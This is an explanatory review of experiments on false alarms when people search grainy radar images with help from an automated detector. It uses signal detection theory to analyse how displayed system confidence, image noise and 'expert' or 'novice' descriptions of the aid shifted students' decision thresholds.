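# False alarms in aided visual search: the effects of poor images and displayed system confidence

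## How false alarms are measured when a person and a detector search together

In aided visual search, a person searches images for a target with advice from an automated detector. Radiologists look for tumours this way, airport screeners for weapons and military analysts for vehicles. The detector, or decision aid, marks a possible target or displays a score for how likely it is that a target is present, and the person makes the final decision. In *Exploring Individual Differences in Reliance on AI-Assisted Visual Search*, Bancilhon, Siqi-Liu and colleagues (2025) describe such cues as information on whether targets are present, where they are, or both.

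A false alarm is a report of a target in an image that contains none. It can lead to a needless biopsy in a clinic or a needless bag search at an airport. In a 2009 experiment with simulated radar images, people gave more false alarms when the detector displayed higher confidence and when the images were noisier. Explaining this result requires careful measurement, because the error can start with the detector or the person, and the most familiar ways of counting errors combine different causes.

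### From the image to the report

In Spain (2009), *The Effects of Automation Expertise, System Confidence, and Image Quality on Trust*, students played the role of an analyst searching radar pictures for enemy vehicles. In a typical trial, a grainy image might appear for one second and vanish. A message would then report that the detector had indicated that a target could be present, with 75% confidence and a red bar filled to three quarters of its length. The student then clicked yes or no.

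The click is the last of several steps. The picture contains some trace of whatever was on the ground, plus noise. As Spain described the simulated detector to the students, it compares the picture with stored templates of targets and computes a score. The display presents the score as words, a number and a bar. The analyst compares this message with the impression already formed from one second of viewing the picture, then reports.

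Random speckle in an empty image may look enough like a tank to get a high score from the detector, which is then the detector's false alarm. If the analyst sees a tank in the speckle without any help, the false alarm is the analyst's own. The analyst may also lean towards no until the detector's displayed confidence of 75% tips the answer to yes. The pair then produced the false alarm together, but the final report doesn't show which way the analyst was leaning. Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000) point out in *Fuzzy signal detection theory* that the same measures can score a human, a machine or the two jointly. A false-alarm figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which of these it describes.

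### Rate, count and share of wrong reports

An image either contains a target or does not, and the answer is yes or no. If the image contains a target, a yes is a hit and a no is a miss. If it does not, a yes is a false alarm and a no is a correct rejection.

The table below shows one observer's responses to two sets of 1,000 images. In both sets, the observer says yes to 93% of the targets and to 31% of the empty images. The sets differ only in their base rate, the share of images that contain a target.

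| | Target in 500 of 1,000 images | Target in 10 of 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 467 | 9 |
| Misses | 33 | 1 |
| False alarms | 154 | 305 |
| Correct rejections | 346 | 685 |
| False-alarm rate (false alarms ÷ empty images) | 31% | 31% |
| Share of "yes" reports that are wrong | 25% | 97% |

The false-alarm rate is the same in both columns because it depends only on how the observer responds to empty images. The number of false alarms doubles because there are about twice as many empty images. The share of reports that are wrong rises from a quarter to 97%. A hospital manager who sees only that last figure might wrongly conclude that the readers have become careless.

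Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler (2013), in *Measures of Reliance and Compliance in Aided Visual Scanning*, use Bayes's theorem to get from the rates to the share of alerts that are right. With hit rate H, false-alarm rate F and base rate p:

share of "yes" reports that are right = pH / [pH + (1 − p)F]

When p is small, the second term in the denominator swamps the first unless F is tiny.

Leaving out the target-absent cases altogether is worse. Heeger's *Signal Detection Theory* gives the example of a Boston commission that reviewed 10,000 medical cases and judged that doctors had handled 100 of them negligently. Patients had sued in only 20 of those 100, a hit rate of 20%, and critics concluded that people sue doctors too rarely. But that conclusion also depends on how many patients sued in the 9,900 cases without negligence. If 9,000 of them did, the opposite conclusion would follow, that people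 sue doctors too often.

The detector's false alarms and the person's should also be counted separately. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, had students watch a gauge for failures while they steered a cursor with a joystick. One group worked with an aid that never missed a failure but raised the alarm on most trials without one. It had 40 hits, no misses, 32 false alarms and 8 correct rejections, for a false-alarm rate of 80%. The students agreed with 35% of its false alarms, or about 11 of the 32. They also occasionally reported a failure when the aid was silent and none had occurred, which brings their own false-alarm rate to roughly 30%. Gauge reading is not image search, but false alarms can be counted the same way in both.

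### Sensitivity and threshold

Signal detection theory measures an observer's ability to tell targets from non-targets separately from their readiness to report a target. Heeger's example is a radiologist looking for tumours. Every scan gives the radiologist some impression, weak or strong, that a tumour is there. The impression tends to be stronger when there is a tumour, but its strength varies. Some of the variation comes from the image, which may have a smudge, a bad spot on the film, or a harmless feature that looks a bit like a tumour. Some comes from the radiologist, whose nervous system does not respond identically each time they look at the same scan.

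A plot of how often each strength of impression occurs shows two overlapping bell curves, one for healthy scans and another, further to the right, for scans with tumours. The radiologist settles on a point along the axis, the decision threshold, and says yes whenever the impression is stronger than that. The proportion of healthy scans beyond the threshold is the false-alarm rate F, and the proportion of tumour scans beyond it is the hit rate H. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, and because the curves overlap, no threshold catches every tumour without any false alarms.

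Two numbers describe this picture:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

Here z is the inverse of the normal distribution function. It converts a proportion into a distance from the mean in standard deviations, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the peaks of the two curves divided by their spread. When d′ is 0, the observer cannot tell targets from non-targets. The threshold measure, c, is the distance from the threshold to the midpoint between the peaks, and a negative value means the observer tends to say yes. The observer in the table above is a worked example from *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999). With H = 0.9332 and F = 0.3085, the z values are 1.5 and −0.5, so d′ = 2 and c = −0.5.

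Suppose this observer starts neutral, with d′ = 2 and c = 0, and the false-alarm rate then rises from 16% to 31%. This increase can happen in two quite different ways.

| | d′ | c | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 | 0 | 84% | 16% |
| Noisier images | 1 | 0 | 69% | 31% |
| Readier to say yes | 2 | −0.5 | 93% | 31% |

In the second row, image quality has dropped. Image quality is the amount of usable information about the target that survives noise, blur, low resolution, clutter or distance. Here noise has doubled the spread of both curves without moving their peaks or the threshold, so more of the empty-image curve lies above the threshold and more of the target curve lies below it. In the last row, image quality has not dropped, but the observer has lowered the threshold, perhaps because a detector displayed 75%. The false-alarm rate is the same in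 both rows, and only the hit rate differs, because it falls when sensitivity drops and rises when the threshold is lowered.

Stanislaw and Todorov recount that in 1949 radiologists were disturbed to find that they classified the same X-ray differently, and that the disagreement went unexplained until researchers traced part of it to different thresholds. Radiologists were then told to read every image once with a lenient threshold and re-read the positives with a strict one.

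A negative shift in c can occur without anyone deciding to be more lenient. If speckle adds target-like evidence to every image, with or without a target, both curves shift to the right while the threshold stays in place, and the formula gives the same c as if the threshold had dropped. Separating d′ from c also requires assuming that both curves are normal and equally wide. Graded ratings can test that assumption but plain yes/no answers cannot, and Stanislaw and Todorov call the equal widths particularly suspect. If the assumption fails, a change in threshold alone can look like a change in sensitivity. Small samples can also produce a false-alarm rate of 0, for which z is minus infinity. When an observer has no false alarms on 20 empty images, analysts commonly substitute half a false alarm, 0.5/20, so the estimate of d′ depends partly on a convention.

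Because d′ applies to both people and machines, it can also show whether they detect better together than alone. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, applied this approach to flight decks and power-plant control rooms, where an automated monitor supports a human one. In the gauge experiment, students without any aid had a d′ of 3.03. The alarm-prone aid alone had a d′ of about 1.4, calculated from its counts with a half-count correction for its perfect hit rate. Students who worked with that aid scored 2.04, which was better than the aid but worse than the unaided students, although they could in principle have ignored it. A stricter test is to compare aided performance with the best result that any combination of person and aid could achieve. *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* compares it with seven statistical models of joint decisions,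 one of them optimal.

### What a displayed 75% means

System confidence is the probability or score that the detector displays for a target being in the image. It is calibrated when it matches how often targets are present, so three quarters of the images marked 75% contain one. Spain calibrated the simulated detector this way, with targets in 75%, 50% and 25% of the images given those ratings.

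Calibration is a different property from sensitivity. A detector that gives every image a 50% rating is perfectly calibrated if half the images contain a target, but it is useless for telling which ones do. Another detector might give 60% to every image with a target and 40% to every empty one. It is poorly calibrated, since all the images rated 60% contain a target, but a cutoff of 50% would separate the two groups without error. Spain's detector was well calibrated and moderately sensitive. With equally many images at each of the three ratings, saying yes only at 75% would catch half of the targets and give false alarms on a sixth of the empty images, a d′ of about 1. The wording of the on-screen message did not help distinguish the images, because it always stated that a target could be present. Read as a plain yes, the message was a false alarm on every empty image.

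Calibration also holds only for the base rate used to establish it. If 75% is the correct rating when half the images contain a target, the same evidence should produce a rating of 25% when one image in ten contains a target.

A detector can therefore display 95% confidence on a set of images and be right on 60% of them. A low rating can also be useful. A calibrated 25% is as informative as a calibrated 75%, because "no target" is right three times out of four at 25%, as often as "target" is right at 75%. In their comments, however, many of Spain's participants associated the 25% rating with poor diagnostic ability, as if it described the detector rather than the image.

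Compliance means reporting a target when the aid indicates that one is or could be present, and reliance means not reporting one when the aid gives no alert. Since Spain's detector always indicated a possible target, compliance in that study was the share of images that got a yes, which counts both hits and false alarms. Suppose that 24 images carry a 75% rating and 18 of them contain a target. An analyst who says yes to 18 of the images has a compliance of 75%, whether those are 18 hits and no false alarms or 12 hits and a false alarm on each of the six empty images.

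Automation bias is the tendency to rely on the aid's advice instead of examining the evidence oneself, and so to follow the advice when it is wrong. Testing for it requires a comparison with what people report on similar images without an aid. High compliance is not sufficient evidence, because following good advice is sensible, and people should lower their threshold somewhat in response to a calibrated confidence of 75%. Agreement with one of the detector's false alarms is not sufficient either, since the same speckle may have fooled both the person and the detector. In the gauge experiment, a d′ of 3.03 with a neutral threshold would correspond to a false-alarm rate of about 6%, but students with the alarm-prone aid said yes to 35% of its false alarms. The figures are rough because each group had only eight students, but a gap that wide suggests that the alarms themselves produced many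 of those answers.

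## The 2009 radar-image experiment

A test for automation bias needs a comparison with unaided judgments, and Spain's radar experiment provided two. A quarter of the images came without advice, and a separate control group did the whole task without a decision aid. The participants were undergraduates at Old Dominion University in Virginia, taking part for extra credit. Of the 115 who started, Spain dropped nine who had answered yes to every image or no to every image. Some of them were probably clicking through for the credit, though a student who agreed with every message and also said yes to every image without advice would have been dropped too. That left 80 students who worked with the aid and 26 in the control group.

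### The task

Enemy tanks, Humvees and soldiers always faced left in the images, and friendly ones always faced right. An image without a target could therefore still contain a friendly tank, and a student who couldn't tell which way it faced might report it as a target.

Spain made all the images grainy with a Photoshop noise filter, set to 100% for "high quality" images and 200% for "low quality" ones. Both kinds were hard to read. In a pilot test, people scored 116 points on the "high quality" images and 106 on the "low quality" ones, while random clicking would score about 100.

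After each yes-or-no answer, the students rated how confident they were in it and how much they trusted the aid's diagnosis, both from 1 to 5. The program then showed them whether they had been right and updated their score. They started with 100 points, gained one for each correct answer and lost one for each error, whether it was a false alarm or a miss. Each student judged 96 images at one noise level, took a short break and then judged 96 at the other. Some began with the clearer images and some with the noisier ones. The whole task took about an hour.

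Each set of 96 images had this composition:

| Advice | Images | With a target | Without a target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% confidence | 24 | 18 | 6 |
| 50% confidence | 24 | 12 | 12 |
| 25% confidence | 24 | 6 | 18 |
| None | 24 | 12 | 12 |

The students did not know these numbers. The instructions described 75% as "considerable evidence" of a target, 50% as "variable evidence" and 25% as "little evidence", and added that the aid might not always be correct and that using it was optional. Students could learn only from the feedback how often each rating went with a target. The bar beside the rating also changed colour, from yellow at 25% through orange to red at 75%, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the number from the effect of the bar's length and colour.

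The advice arrived after the picture had gone and did not give a location, so it could change the decision but not the search. A radiologist can go back to a marked spot on a scan, but Spain's results do not show whether doing so would expose a false alarm or make a harmless smudge look more suspicious.

### False-alarm rates

Half of the aided students read that their aid was an "expert" system and half that it was a "novice" one, although the two gave identical advice. These are the average false-alarm rates of the 80 aided students, broken down by each factor in turn:

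| Factor | Condition | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Displayed confidence | 25% | 36% |
| | 50% | 48% |
| | 75% | 63% |
| Image quality | Clearer | 42% |
| | Noisier | 55% |
| Description of the aid | "Novice" | 45% |
| | "Expert" | 51% |
| Session | First | 52% |
| | Second | 48% |
| | Third | 45% |

Displayed confidence made the largest difference, with 27 percentage points between the lowest and highest ratings. The steps between the three ratings were 12 and 15 percentage points, which is close to linear, and the test for a linear trend was significant, although three ratings can give only limited evidence of a straight line. Noise made a difference of 13 percentage points, and the description of the aid made a difference of 6.

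Spain does not give the false-alarm rate for images without advice, but since each kind of advice came equally often, the other averages imply a rate of about 46%. Compared with no advice, a displayed confidence of 75% raised the rate by about 17 points, 50% hardly changed it, and 25% lowered it by about 10 points. Spain lists the rise in false alarms among the drawbacks of showing confidence, but on this comparison low confidence ratings also prevented some.

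The false-alarm rate was higher for images marked 75% than for those marked 25%, but the number of false alarms was lower. Over both sets of images, each student saw only 12 target-absent images marked 75% but 36 marked 25%, which at the average rates gives about 8 and 13 false alarms respectively. An officer reviewing a log of false reports from this experiment would therefore see more with low ratings than with high ones, and might wrongly conclude that high ratings are safe.

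Each student's false-alarm rate at 75% is also imprecise, because the student saw only six target-absent images at each noise level. One more false alarm raises the rate by 17 points. The averages across students are much more precise. Based on the spread Spain reports, the standard error of each average in the confidence rows is under three points, so the differences between them are unlikely to be due to chance.

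These analyses were exploratory. Spain had made predictions about trust, compliance, sensitivity and threshold, and decided to examine false-alarm rates after seeing the performance results. This gives little reason to doubt the effects of confidence and image quality, because both were very large relative to the variation between students, and Spain had predicted that students would say yes more readily at high confidence and on poor images. The effect of the "expert" description is more likely to be due to chance, because its p-value was .016 and the dissertation contains dozens of tests.

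The students may have chosen yes less often, or read the pictures better, as the rate declined from 52% to 45% over the sessions. Better reading alone would have raised hits while lowering false alarms, leaving the overall share of yes answers about the same. That share also fell, so growing reluctance to say yes explains at least part of the decline.

Spain does not make clear what a session was, listing three sessions in the design but describing two in the procedure, one for each noise level. The analyses include all three sessions at both noise levels, so a session was most likely a third of a 96-image set. If so, each student saw only two target-absent images marked 75% per session at each noise level, too few to show in detail how false alarms at high confidence changed over time.

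### What the control group rules out

The images marked 75% contained more targets than the images marked 25%, so a higher share of yes answers could reflect the additional targets rather than the displayed confidence. The false-alarm rate avoids that problem, but the target-absent images that Spain assigned to the 75% group could by chance have looked more like targets than the others.

The control group rules that out. Those students saw the same groups of images with no message, and in every group their false-alarm rate stayed level and they reported a target about half the time. Their threshold was neutral throughout, with c at 0.01 on the images that would have carried a 25% rating and −0.02 on those that would have carried 75%. Among the aided students, c was 0.26 at 25%, −0.09 at 50% and −0.54 at 75%. On images without advice, their c was −0.01, as neutral as in the control group,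 so the aid shifted their threshold only when it displayed a message.

Spain concludes from the control group that system confidence, and not the base rate, influenced how often students reported a target. The comparison does not establish this, because the aided students received feedback after every answer and could have learned that a red bar usually meant a target and a yellow one usually didn't. The control students got the same feedback but saw no bar, so they could not have learned this. Elsewhere in the dissertation, Spain suggests that students may have adjusted both their trust and their compliance to the frequency of targets at each rating. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would have to make the displayed confidence differ from the actual frequency of targets, for instance by showing 75% on images of which only half contain a target.

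In the first session, students said yes to 74% of the clearer images marked 75% and to 36% of those marked 25%. A gap that wide suggests that they took the number, or the colour, more or less at face value from the start. However, they had done practice trials, and the first session included feedback, so some quick learning could have contributed.

### Compliance and trust

Across all images, students said yes to 36% of those marked 25%, 54% of those marked 50% and 75% of those marked 75%. Spain treats the displayed figure as the optimal level of compliance, so students should say yes to 75% of the images marked 75%. By that standard, they over-complied at 25%, whatever the noise level or the description of the aid. On the noisier images, students with the "expert" aid also over-complied at the two higher ratings, saying yes to 64% of the images marked 50% and 82% of those marked 75%.

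Under the experiment's scoring, students who could make out nothing in a picture would earn the most points by saying yes to every image marked 75% and no to every image marked 25%. Their false-alarm rate would then be 100% at the high rating and zero at the low one. Compared with this strategy, the actual students made too few false alarms at 75% and too many at 25%. Their 63% false-alarm rate at high confidence therefore partly reflects reluctance to use the aid, and does not by itself show that they trusted it too much. In a military setting, where a false alarm could mean an attack on a friendly vehicle, the best policy would be very different, and Spain acknowledges that losing a point is a poor substitute for that consequence.

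The trust ratings did not closely match these answers. On the five-point scale, students gave the aid's diagnosis an average of 2.49 at 25% confidence, 2.57 at 50% and 3.07 at 75%. The difference between the lower two ratings was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons, although compliance rose by 18 points between them. The wording of the question, "Do you trust the system's diagnosis?", may partly explain the mismatch. When a message gives 25% confidence that a target could be present, a student might sensibly answer that there is no target. That student believes the number but rejects the "diagnosis", and could give almost any trust rating. Spain also suspects that some students rated the system as a whole rather than its advice on the image they had just seen.

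*Transparent systems, opaque results* reports that a meta-analysis by Patton and Wickens found only a weak correlation between trust and compliance across studies, possibly because different things drive them. A heavy workload, for example, may make people comply more without making them trust the aid more. Similarly, students in the radar experiment trusted the aid slightly less on the noisier images (2.63 against 2.78) but made more false alarms on them. Surveying analysts about their trust in their detector would therefore be a poor way to predict how many false alarms they will make.

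### Sensitivity and the score

By the usual measure, d′, the aid did not make students better at telling targets from non-targets. Aided students averaged 0.29 and the control group 0.31, a difference well within chance. Both figures are very low. An observer with a d′ of 0.3 and a neutral threshold catches about 56% of targets and gives false alarms on about 44% of the other images. Even on the clearer images, the average d′ was between 0.45 and 0.79, depending on the rating.

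Spain's figure of 0.29 appears to be an average of d′ values computed separately for images marked 25%, 50% and 75%, since the separate values in the dissertation's summary table also average about 0.3. Such an average leaves out the only thing the aid contributed, which was the difference between the ratings. All the images marked 75%, for example, came with the same message, so the message could not help anyone separate those with targets from those without. A student could therefore have used the aid perfectly and still shown no gain on this measure.

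The points score does include that contribution. Aided students averaged 127 points on the clearer images and 109 on the noisier ones. If the score restarted at 100 for each set of 96 images, as seems likely from these averages, they were right on 64% and 55% of the images, or 59% overall. A neutral observer with the control group's d′ would be right about 56% of the time. The aid therefore seems to have helped a little by indicating which images were more likely to contain a target, not by improving how well students read the images themselves.

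The students could have gained more from the system's advice. Someone who ignored the pictures, said yes when the system displayed 75% and no when it displayed 25%, and guessed on the rest would be right on 62.5% of the images and have an expected score of 124. The students scored only slightly more than this on the clearer images. On the noisier ones they scored 15 points less, so combining the advice with their own weak impressions worked less well than following the advice alone.

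The separate d′ values should also be interpreted with care. A student who says yes to all 24 images marked 75% has shown no ability to tell those with targets from those without, so d′ should be zero. But with the half-count correction for rates of 0 or 1, the hit rate becomes 17.5/18 and the false-alarm rate 5.5/6, which gives a d′ of 0.53 only because there were three times as many images with targets as without. Spain does not state which correction the analysis used. If it was this one, students who followed the aid blindly would appear to have a slight ability to tell the images apart.

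The summary table's columns for the noisier images also conflict with the text. The table lists compliance with the "expert" aid as 41% at a displayed confidence of 50% and 64% at 75%, but the text gives those figures for 25% and 50%. The table also shows students as most ready to say yes at 25% confidence, the reverse of what the text and graphs report. The columns seem to have been mixed up, so the text is the safer source for individual ratings. An average across all the columns, such as the one for d′ above, does not depend on their order.

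### "Expert" and "novice" descriptions of the same aid

Before the task, each aided student read a short description of the aid. One version called it Super Contrast Detector and said it came from the nation's top military research firm, had an extensive database and highly effective algorithms, and was already being used by the Department of Defense in the Middle East. The other version called it Contrast Detector and said it came from a small technical college in the Midwest, had a limited database and relatively ineffective algorithms, and had tested below the military standard. Students had to answer questions about the description correctly before they could begin.

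The descriptions initially affected trust as intended. On a seven-point scale, students gave the "expert" aid an initial trust rating of 4.82 and the "novice" aid 3.64. An hour of feedback on the aids' identical advice narrowed the gap, with ratings falling to 3.31 and 2.84. When asked how reliable the aid had been, students put the "expert" at 57% and the "novice" at 50%, a difference that just missed statistical significance.

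Students had a higher false-alarm rate with the "expert" aid (51%) than with the "novice" (45%). Their threshold was also lower with the "expert", with an average c of −0.17 compared with −0.03. Describing the aid as an expert therefore had a similar effect to showing a higher confidence rating, but a much weaker one.

No group used the aid without a description, so it isn't clear whether the flattering description raised false alarms or the unflattering one lowered them. The "novice" group's threshold was close to the control group's, which might suggest that the "expert" description caused most of the difference. But Madhavan, in *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, found that even a lukewarm description can raise trust. Forty students at the same university searched X-ray images of luggage for knives with an automated aid. Half knew nothing about the aid, while the others read about its development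 and functions and learned that its credibility was not yet established. Those who read the description trusted the aid more, with a rating of 6.90 against 5.59. They also agreed with its "target present" messages more often, 62% of the time against 55%, though that difference missed the usual cutoff for statistical significance (p = .07).

If any description raises trust, Spain's "novice" group may also have complied more than students who knew nothing about their aid, and the 6-point difference would understate the effect of descriptions. However, the experiments are only loosely comparable, because Madhavan's aid reported only "present" or "absent", with no confidence rating, and the measure of agreement with its alerts combines hits and false alarms.

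### The study with 41 participants

In *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, a 2009 conference paper, Spain and Bliss reported a smaller version of the experiment. Bliss had supervised the dissertation. The 41 students did the same radar task, with the same three confidence ratings and the same number of images without advice. Each image contained ten objects and had one of two noise levels, and the aid was described as either expert or novice. The experiment had no control group, and the paper does not report trust ratings.

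It does give the false-alarm rates for each noise level separately:

| | 25% | 50% | 75% | No advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearer images | 26% | 40% | 63% | 36% |
| Noisier images | 41% | 58% | 81% | 57% |

False alarms increased with displayed confidence at both noise levels, and they were more common on the noisier images at every confidence rating. The results in the no-advice column support the estimate from the larger study. Compared with no advice, a displayed confidence of 50% made little difference to the false-alarm rate, while 25% lowered it by 10 percentage points on the clearer images and 16 on the noisier ones.

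Describing the aid as "expert" or "novice" had a less consistent effect. It had no detectable effect on false alarms with the clearer images, or with the noisier images at 25% confidence. With the noisier images at 75%, students with the "expert" aid had a false-alarm rate of 87%, against 74% with the "novice", but the difference was not significant (p = .09). At 50% the rates were 68% and 58%, a difference Spain and Bliss report as significant. One of these numbers must be a misprint, because the paper also gives 58% as the average of the two groups; a "novice" rate of about 49% would fit. *Automation Trust Research Nets Winning Paper for Spain, Bliss*, Old Dominion University's announcement of a prize for the paper, says that participants were more likely to confirm targets falsely identified by the "expert" system. The data support that only for the noisier images at 50% confidence, with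 a hint of it at 75%.

This study may not be an independent replication of the dissertation. Both came from the same laboratory in the same year and used the same software and the same kind of students, and neither publication explains whether the 41 participants in this study are among the dissertation's 115. If all 41 were among the dissertation's 80 aided students, the other 39 must have had false-alarm rates of about 39%, 47% and 54% at the three ratings. Their rate would have risen by about 15 points from the lowest rating to the highest, compared with about 38 points among the 41. The effect would then have varied considerably within one sample, rather than appearing in two separate ones.

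## How displayed confidence changes the decision to report a target

In Spain's radar experiment, the false-alarm rate rose from 36% to 63% as displayed confidence increased. This rise alone doesn't show poor judgment. Someone who learns that three quarters of a group of images contain a target should be readier to report one, and will then also report more targets that aren't there. Whether the students relied on the detector too much or too little depends on how much readier an ideal analyst would have become to report a target.

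### The best threshold for each rating

Suppose the displayed confidence is calibrated, so that a share p of the images with a given rating contain a target. The rating alone then puts the odds of a target at p/(1 − p), or 3 to 1 for a rating of 75%. The picture adds an impression of some strength x, measured from the midpoint between the two bell curves for images with and without a target. If the curves are normal and equally wide, an impression of strength x is e^(d′x) times as likely to come from an image with a target as from one without. Multiplying the two gives the odds in light of both the rating and the picture:

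odds of a target = [p / (1 − p)] × e^(d′x)

Whether those odds justify a yes depends on the cost of each error. Let k be the cost of a false alarm relative to a miss. If a false alarm is three times as bad, k is 3, and the analyst should say yes only when the odds of a target are better than 3 to 1. Setting the odds equal to k and solving for x gives the best threshold:

c = ln[k(1 − p)/p] / d′

The false-alarm rate is the share of the target-absent curve that lies beyond this threshold:

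F = Φ(−c − d′/2)

Φ is the normal distribution function, which converts a distance in standard deviations into a proportion. If an analyst has a d′ of 1, the rating is 75% and both kinds of error are equally serious, then (1 − p)/p is 1/3, its logarithm is −1.10, and c is also −1.10. The false-alarm rate is Φ(1.10 − 0.5) = Φ(0.60), or 73%.

With k = 1, this is the rule that *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* takes from a 1985 model by Robinson and Sorkin, in which the person sets a separate threshold for each message from the aid. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) applies the same reasoning to a detector that outputs only yes or no, where the ideal person needs two thresholds. With Spain's three ratings, the ideal person needs three.

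The formula assumes that the person's impression is independent of the detector's evidence. If the same patch of speckle looked like a target to the person and raised the detector's confidence, multiplying the odds would count it twice. This was not a concern in the radar experiment, where the detector was simulated and the control group found the images in each rating group equally easy to mistake for targets.

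Spain's scoring deducted one point for either kind of error, so k was 1. The table compares the ideal false-alarm rates under that scoring with the students' rates. The ideal rates are calculated from the formula, with the threshold c in brackets.

| | 25% confidence | 50% confidence | 75% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal analyst, d′ = 2 | 6% (0.55) | 16% (0) | 33% (−0.55) |
| Ideal analyst, d′ = 1 | 5% (1.10) | 31% (0) | 73% (−1.10) |
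| Ideal analyst, d′ = 0.3 | near 0% (3.66) | 44% (0) | near 100% (−3.66) |
| Spain's students, d′ about 0.3 | 36% (0.26) | 48% (−0.09) | 63% (−0.54) |

An analyst should rely more on the rating when less is visible in the picture. At a d′ of 2, a picture that looks clearly empty can outweigh a rating of 75%. At a d′ of 0.3, almost no impression is strong enough to overcome odds of 3 to 1, so the best policy is to report a target in nearly every image marked 75% and almost none marked 25%.

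This effect can be cancelled if a false alarm is worse than a miss. If it is three times as bad, then at 75% confidence the term k(1 − p)/p is 1 and its logarithm is zero, so the best threshold is neutral whatever the analyst's d′, and the analyst has no reason to lean towards yes. In general, the threshold is neutral at a break-even confidence of k/(1 + k). This is 50% when the errors are equally bad and 90% when a false alarm is nine times as bad as a miss. When a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, as it might be for a bomb in a suitcase, it is only 10%.

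### How far the students moved

The students' thresholds moved in the right direction but much too little. With a d′ of about 0.3, the thresholds should have moved 3.66 units from neutral at both the 75% and 25% ratings. They moved 0.54 units at 75% and 0.26 at 25%, which is 15% and 7% of the ideal distance.

That comparison is a little unfair, because 24 images per rating are too few to measure a threshold of 3.66. With the usual half-count correction, a student who said yes to all 24 images marked 75% would get a c of about −1.65. Even so, the average student moved only a third of the way to that limit. The students also fell short on the clearer images, not just on the noisier, nearly unreadable ones. For the clearer images, Spain reports a d′ of 0.79 at the low rating and 0.45 at the high one, so the best thresholds would have been about 1.39 and −2.44. The students' thresholds were 0.30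 and −0.51, each about a fifth of the way to the best value.

These small shifts are enough to explain the false-alarm rates. An observer with a d′ of 0.3 and the students' average thresholds would give false alarms on 34%, 48% and 65% of the target-absent images, close to the 36%, 48% and 63% that Spain found.

Psychologists have for decades called this pattern "sluggish beta", after the symbol for another measure of the threshold. *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (2020) reviews early laboratory work and applied studies of visual inspection and dental images, in which people adjusted their thresholds too little for how common targets were and for the consequences of errors. People also adjust too little when they receive advice. In an early series of three experiments, participants listened for a sound while a visual cue indicated when it was likely.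 The experimenters varied how audible the sound was, how valid the cue was and how readily it appeared. Participants' thresholds differed with and without the cue, but by clearly less than they should have. Two later studies of a simulated production task, with a red or green warning light, found the same result.

Caution about one kind of error can't explain the radar results. By the formula, the students' threshold at 75% would have been ideal if a false alarm were about two and a half times as bad as a miss, and their threshold at 25% if a miss were nearly three times as bad as a false alarm. These weightings contradict each other, and at 50% the students behaved as if the errors were about equally bad, which is how Spain scored them.

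A more plausible explanation is that the students overestimated how well they could read the pictures. A threshold of −0.54 at 75% is almost exactly right for someone with a d′ of 2. A student who thought a one-second glimpse of a speckled picture was fairly reliable would have good reason to overrule the detector quite often. This explanation works less well at 25%, where a threshold of 0.26 would be right only for someone with a d′ of about 4, who would have little need for the detector.

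### Probability matching

Spain explains many of the answers as probability matching, which means saying yes at a rate equal to the stated probability instead of always choosing the more likely answer. This fits the students' yes rates well at 75% and 50%, but not at 25%, where they said yes to 36% of the images.

Matching makes poor use of the rating. Suppose the picture is illegible and the rating is 75%. Saying yes every time is right 75% of the time, but saying yes at random to three quarters of the images is right only 62.5% of the time, because most of the no answers fall on images with a target. At the high rating, matching produces fewer false alarms than always saying yes, but more misses.

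The best-known demonstration with a decision aid is a 2002 experiment by Wiegmann, which Swanson (2010) summarises in *Response Criterion Placement Modulates the Effects of Graded Alerting Systems*. Participants who agreed with an aid most of the time were about as accurate as the aid, so with an 80% reliable aid they were right 80% of the time. Those who agreed less often did worse. Spain adds that the participants who matched could not accurately estimate the aid's reliability, and that Wiegmann blamed the effort of tracking their own performance and the aid's at once.

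Wiegmann's participants had no access to the raw data, so they had nothing to weigh against the aid's advice. Students in the radar task had seen a picture, so their average yes rate of 75% is weaker evidence of matching. An analyst who ignored the rating would say yes to about half the images, and an ideal analyst with a d′ of 0.3 would say yes to nearly all of them. A student who used the rating but gave it too little weight could therefore say yes 75% of the time without matching.

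The variation between students also suggests that they used different strategies. On the clearer images marked 75%, their yes rates had a standard deviation of 18 percentage points. If every student had had a 75% chance of saying yes to each of the 24 images, the standard deviation would have been about 9 points. Some students must have followed the high rating much more closely than others.

*Benchmarking Aided Decision Making* uses the same term for a different strategy, in which the person matches how often they defer to the aid, not how often they say yes. With an aid that is right 80% of the time, this person gives the aid's answer on 80% of the trials and their own on the rest. Spain's students deferred far less than that. Their false-alarm rates match what would result from blindly following the rating on about a third of the images marked 75% and a fifth of those marked 25%, and ignoring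 it on the rest.

Someone who occasionally defers to the aid does not shift their threshold by doing so, but the usual calculation of c would show a shift. Any strategy that favors agreeing with the aid makes people look more lenient after the aid's "yes" and stricter after its "no". For this reason, *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making* treats the evidence that people shift their thresholds too little as tentative. *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) describes this older view as a "sluggish" version of Robinson and Sorkin's model and tests it.

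If a confidence rating of 75% lowers people's threshold for reporting a target, the extra false alarms will come from ambiguous images. If the rating instead makes people sometimes defer to the system, they will report some targets in images that look plainly empty. An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by checking whether a high rating also raises false alarms on images that unaided viewers almost always reject.

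### Confidence as a grade for the detector

Many students treated the confidence rating as a grade for the detector. They wrote afterwards that they relied on the detector only when the rating was 75%, because they thought the detector was wrong at 50% and 25%. Spain describes this as judging the detector by a surface cue, as a shopper might judge a product by its brand, instead of working out how often a target accompanied each rating.

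If all the students had done this, they would have ignored the detector at 25%, and their false-alarm rate would have stayed at about 46%, the same as without advice. It fell to 36%, so on average they did take a low rating as evidence against a target, regardless of what they wrote in their comments.

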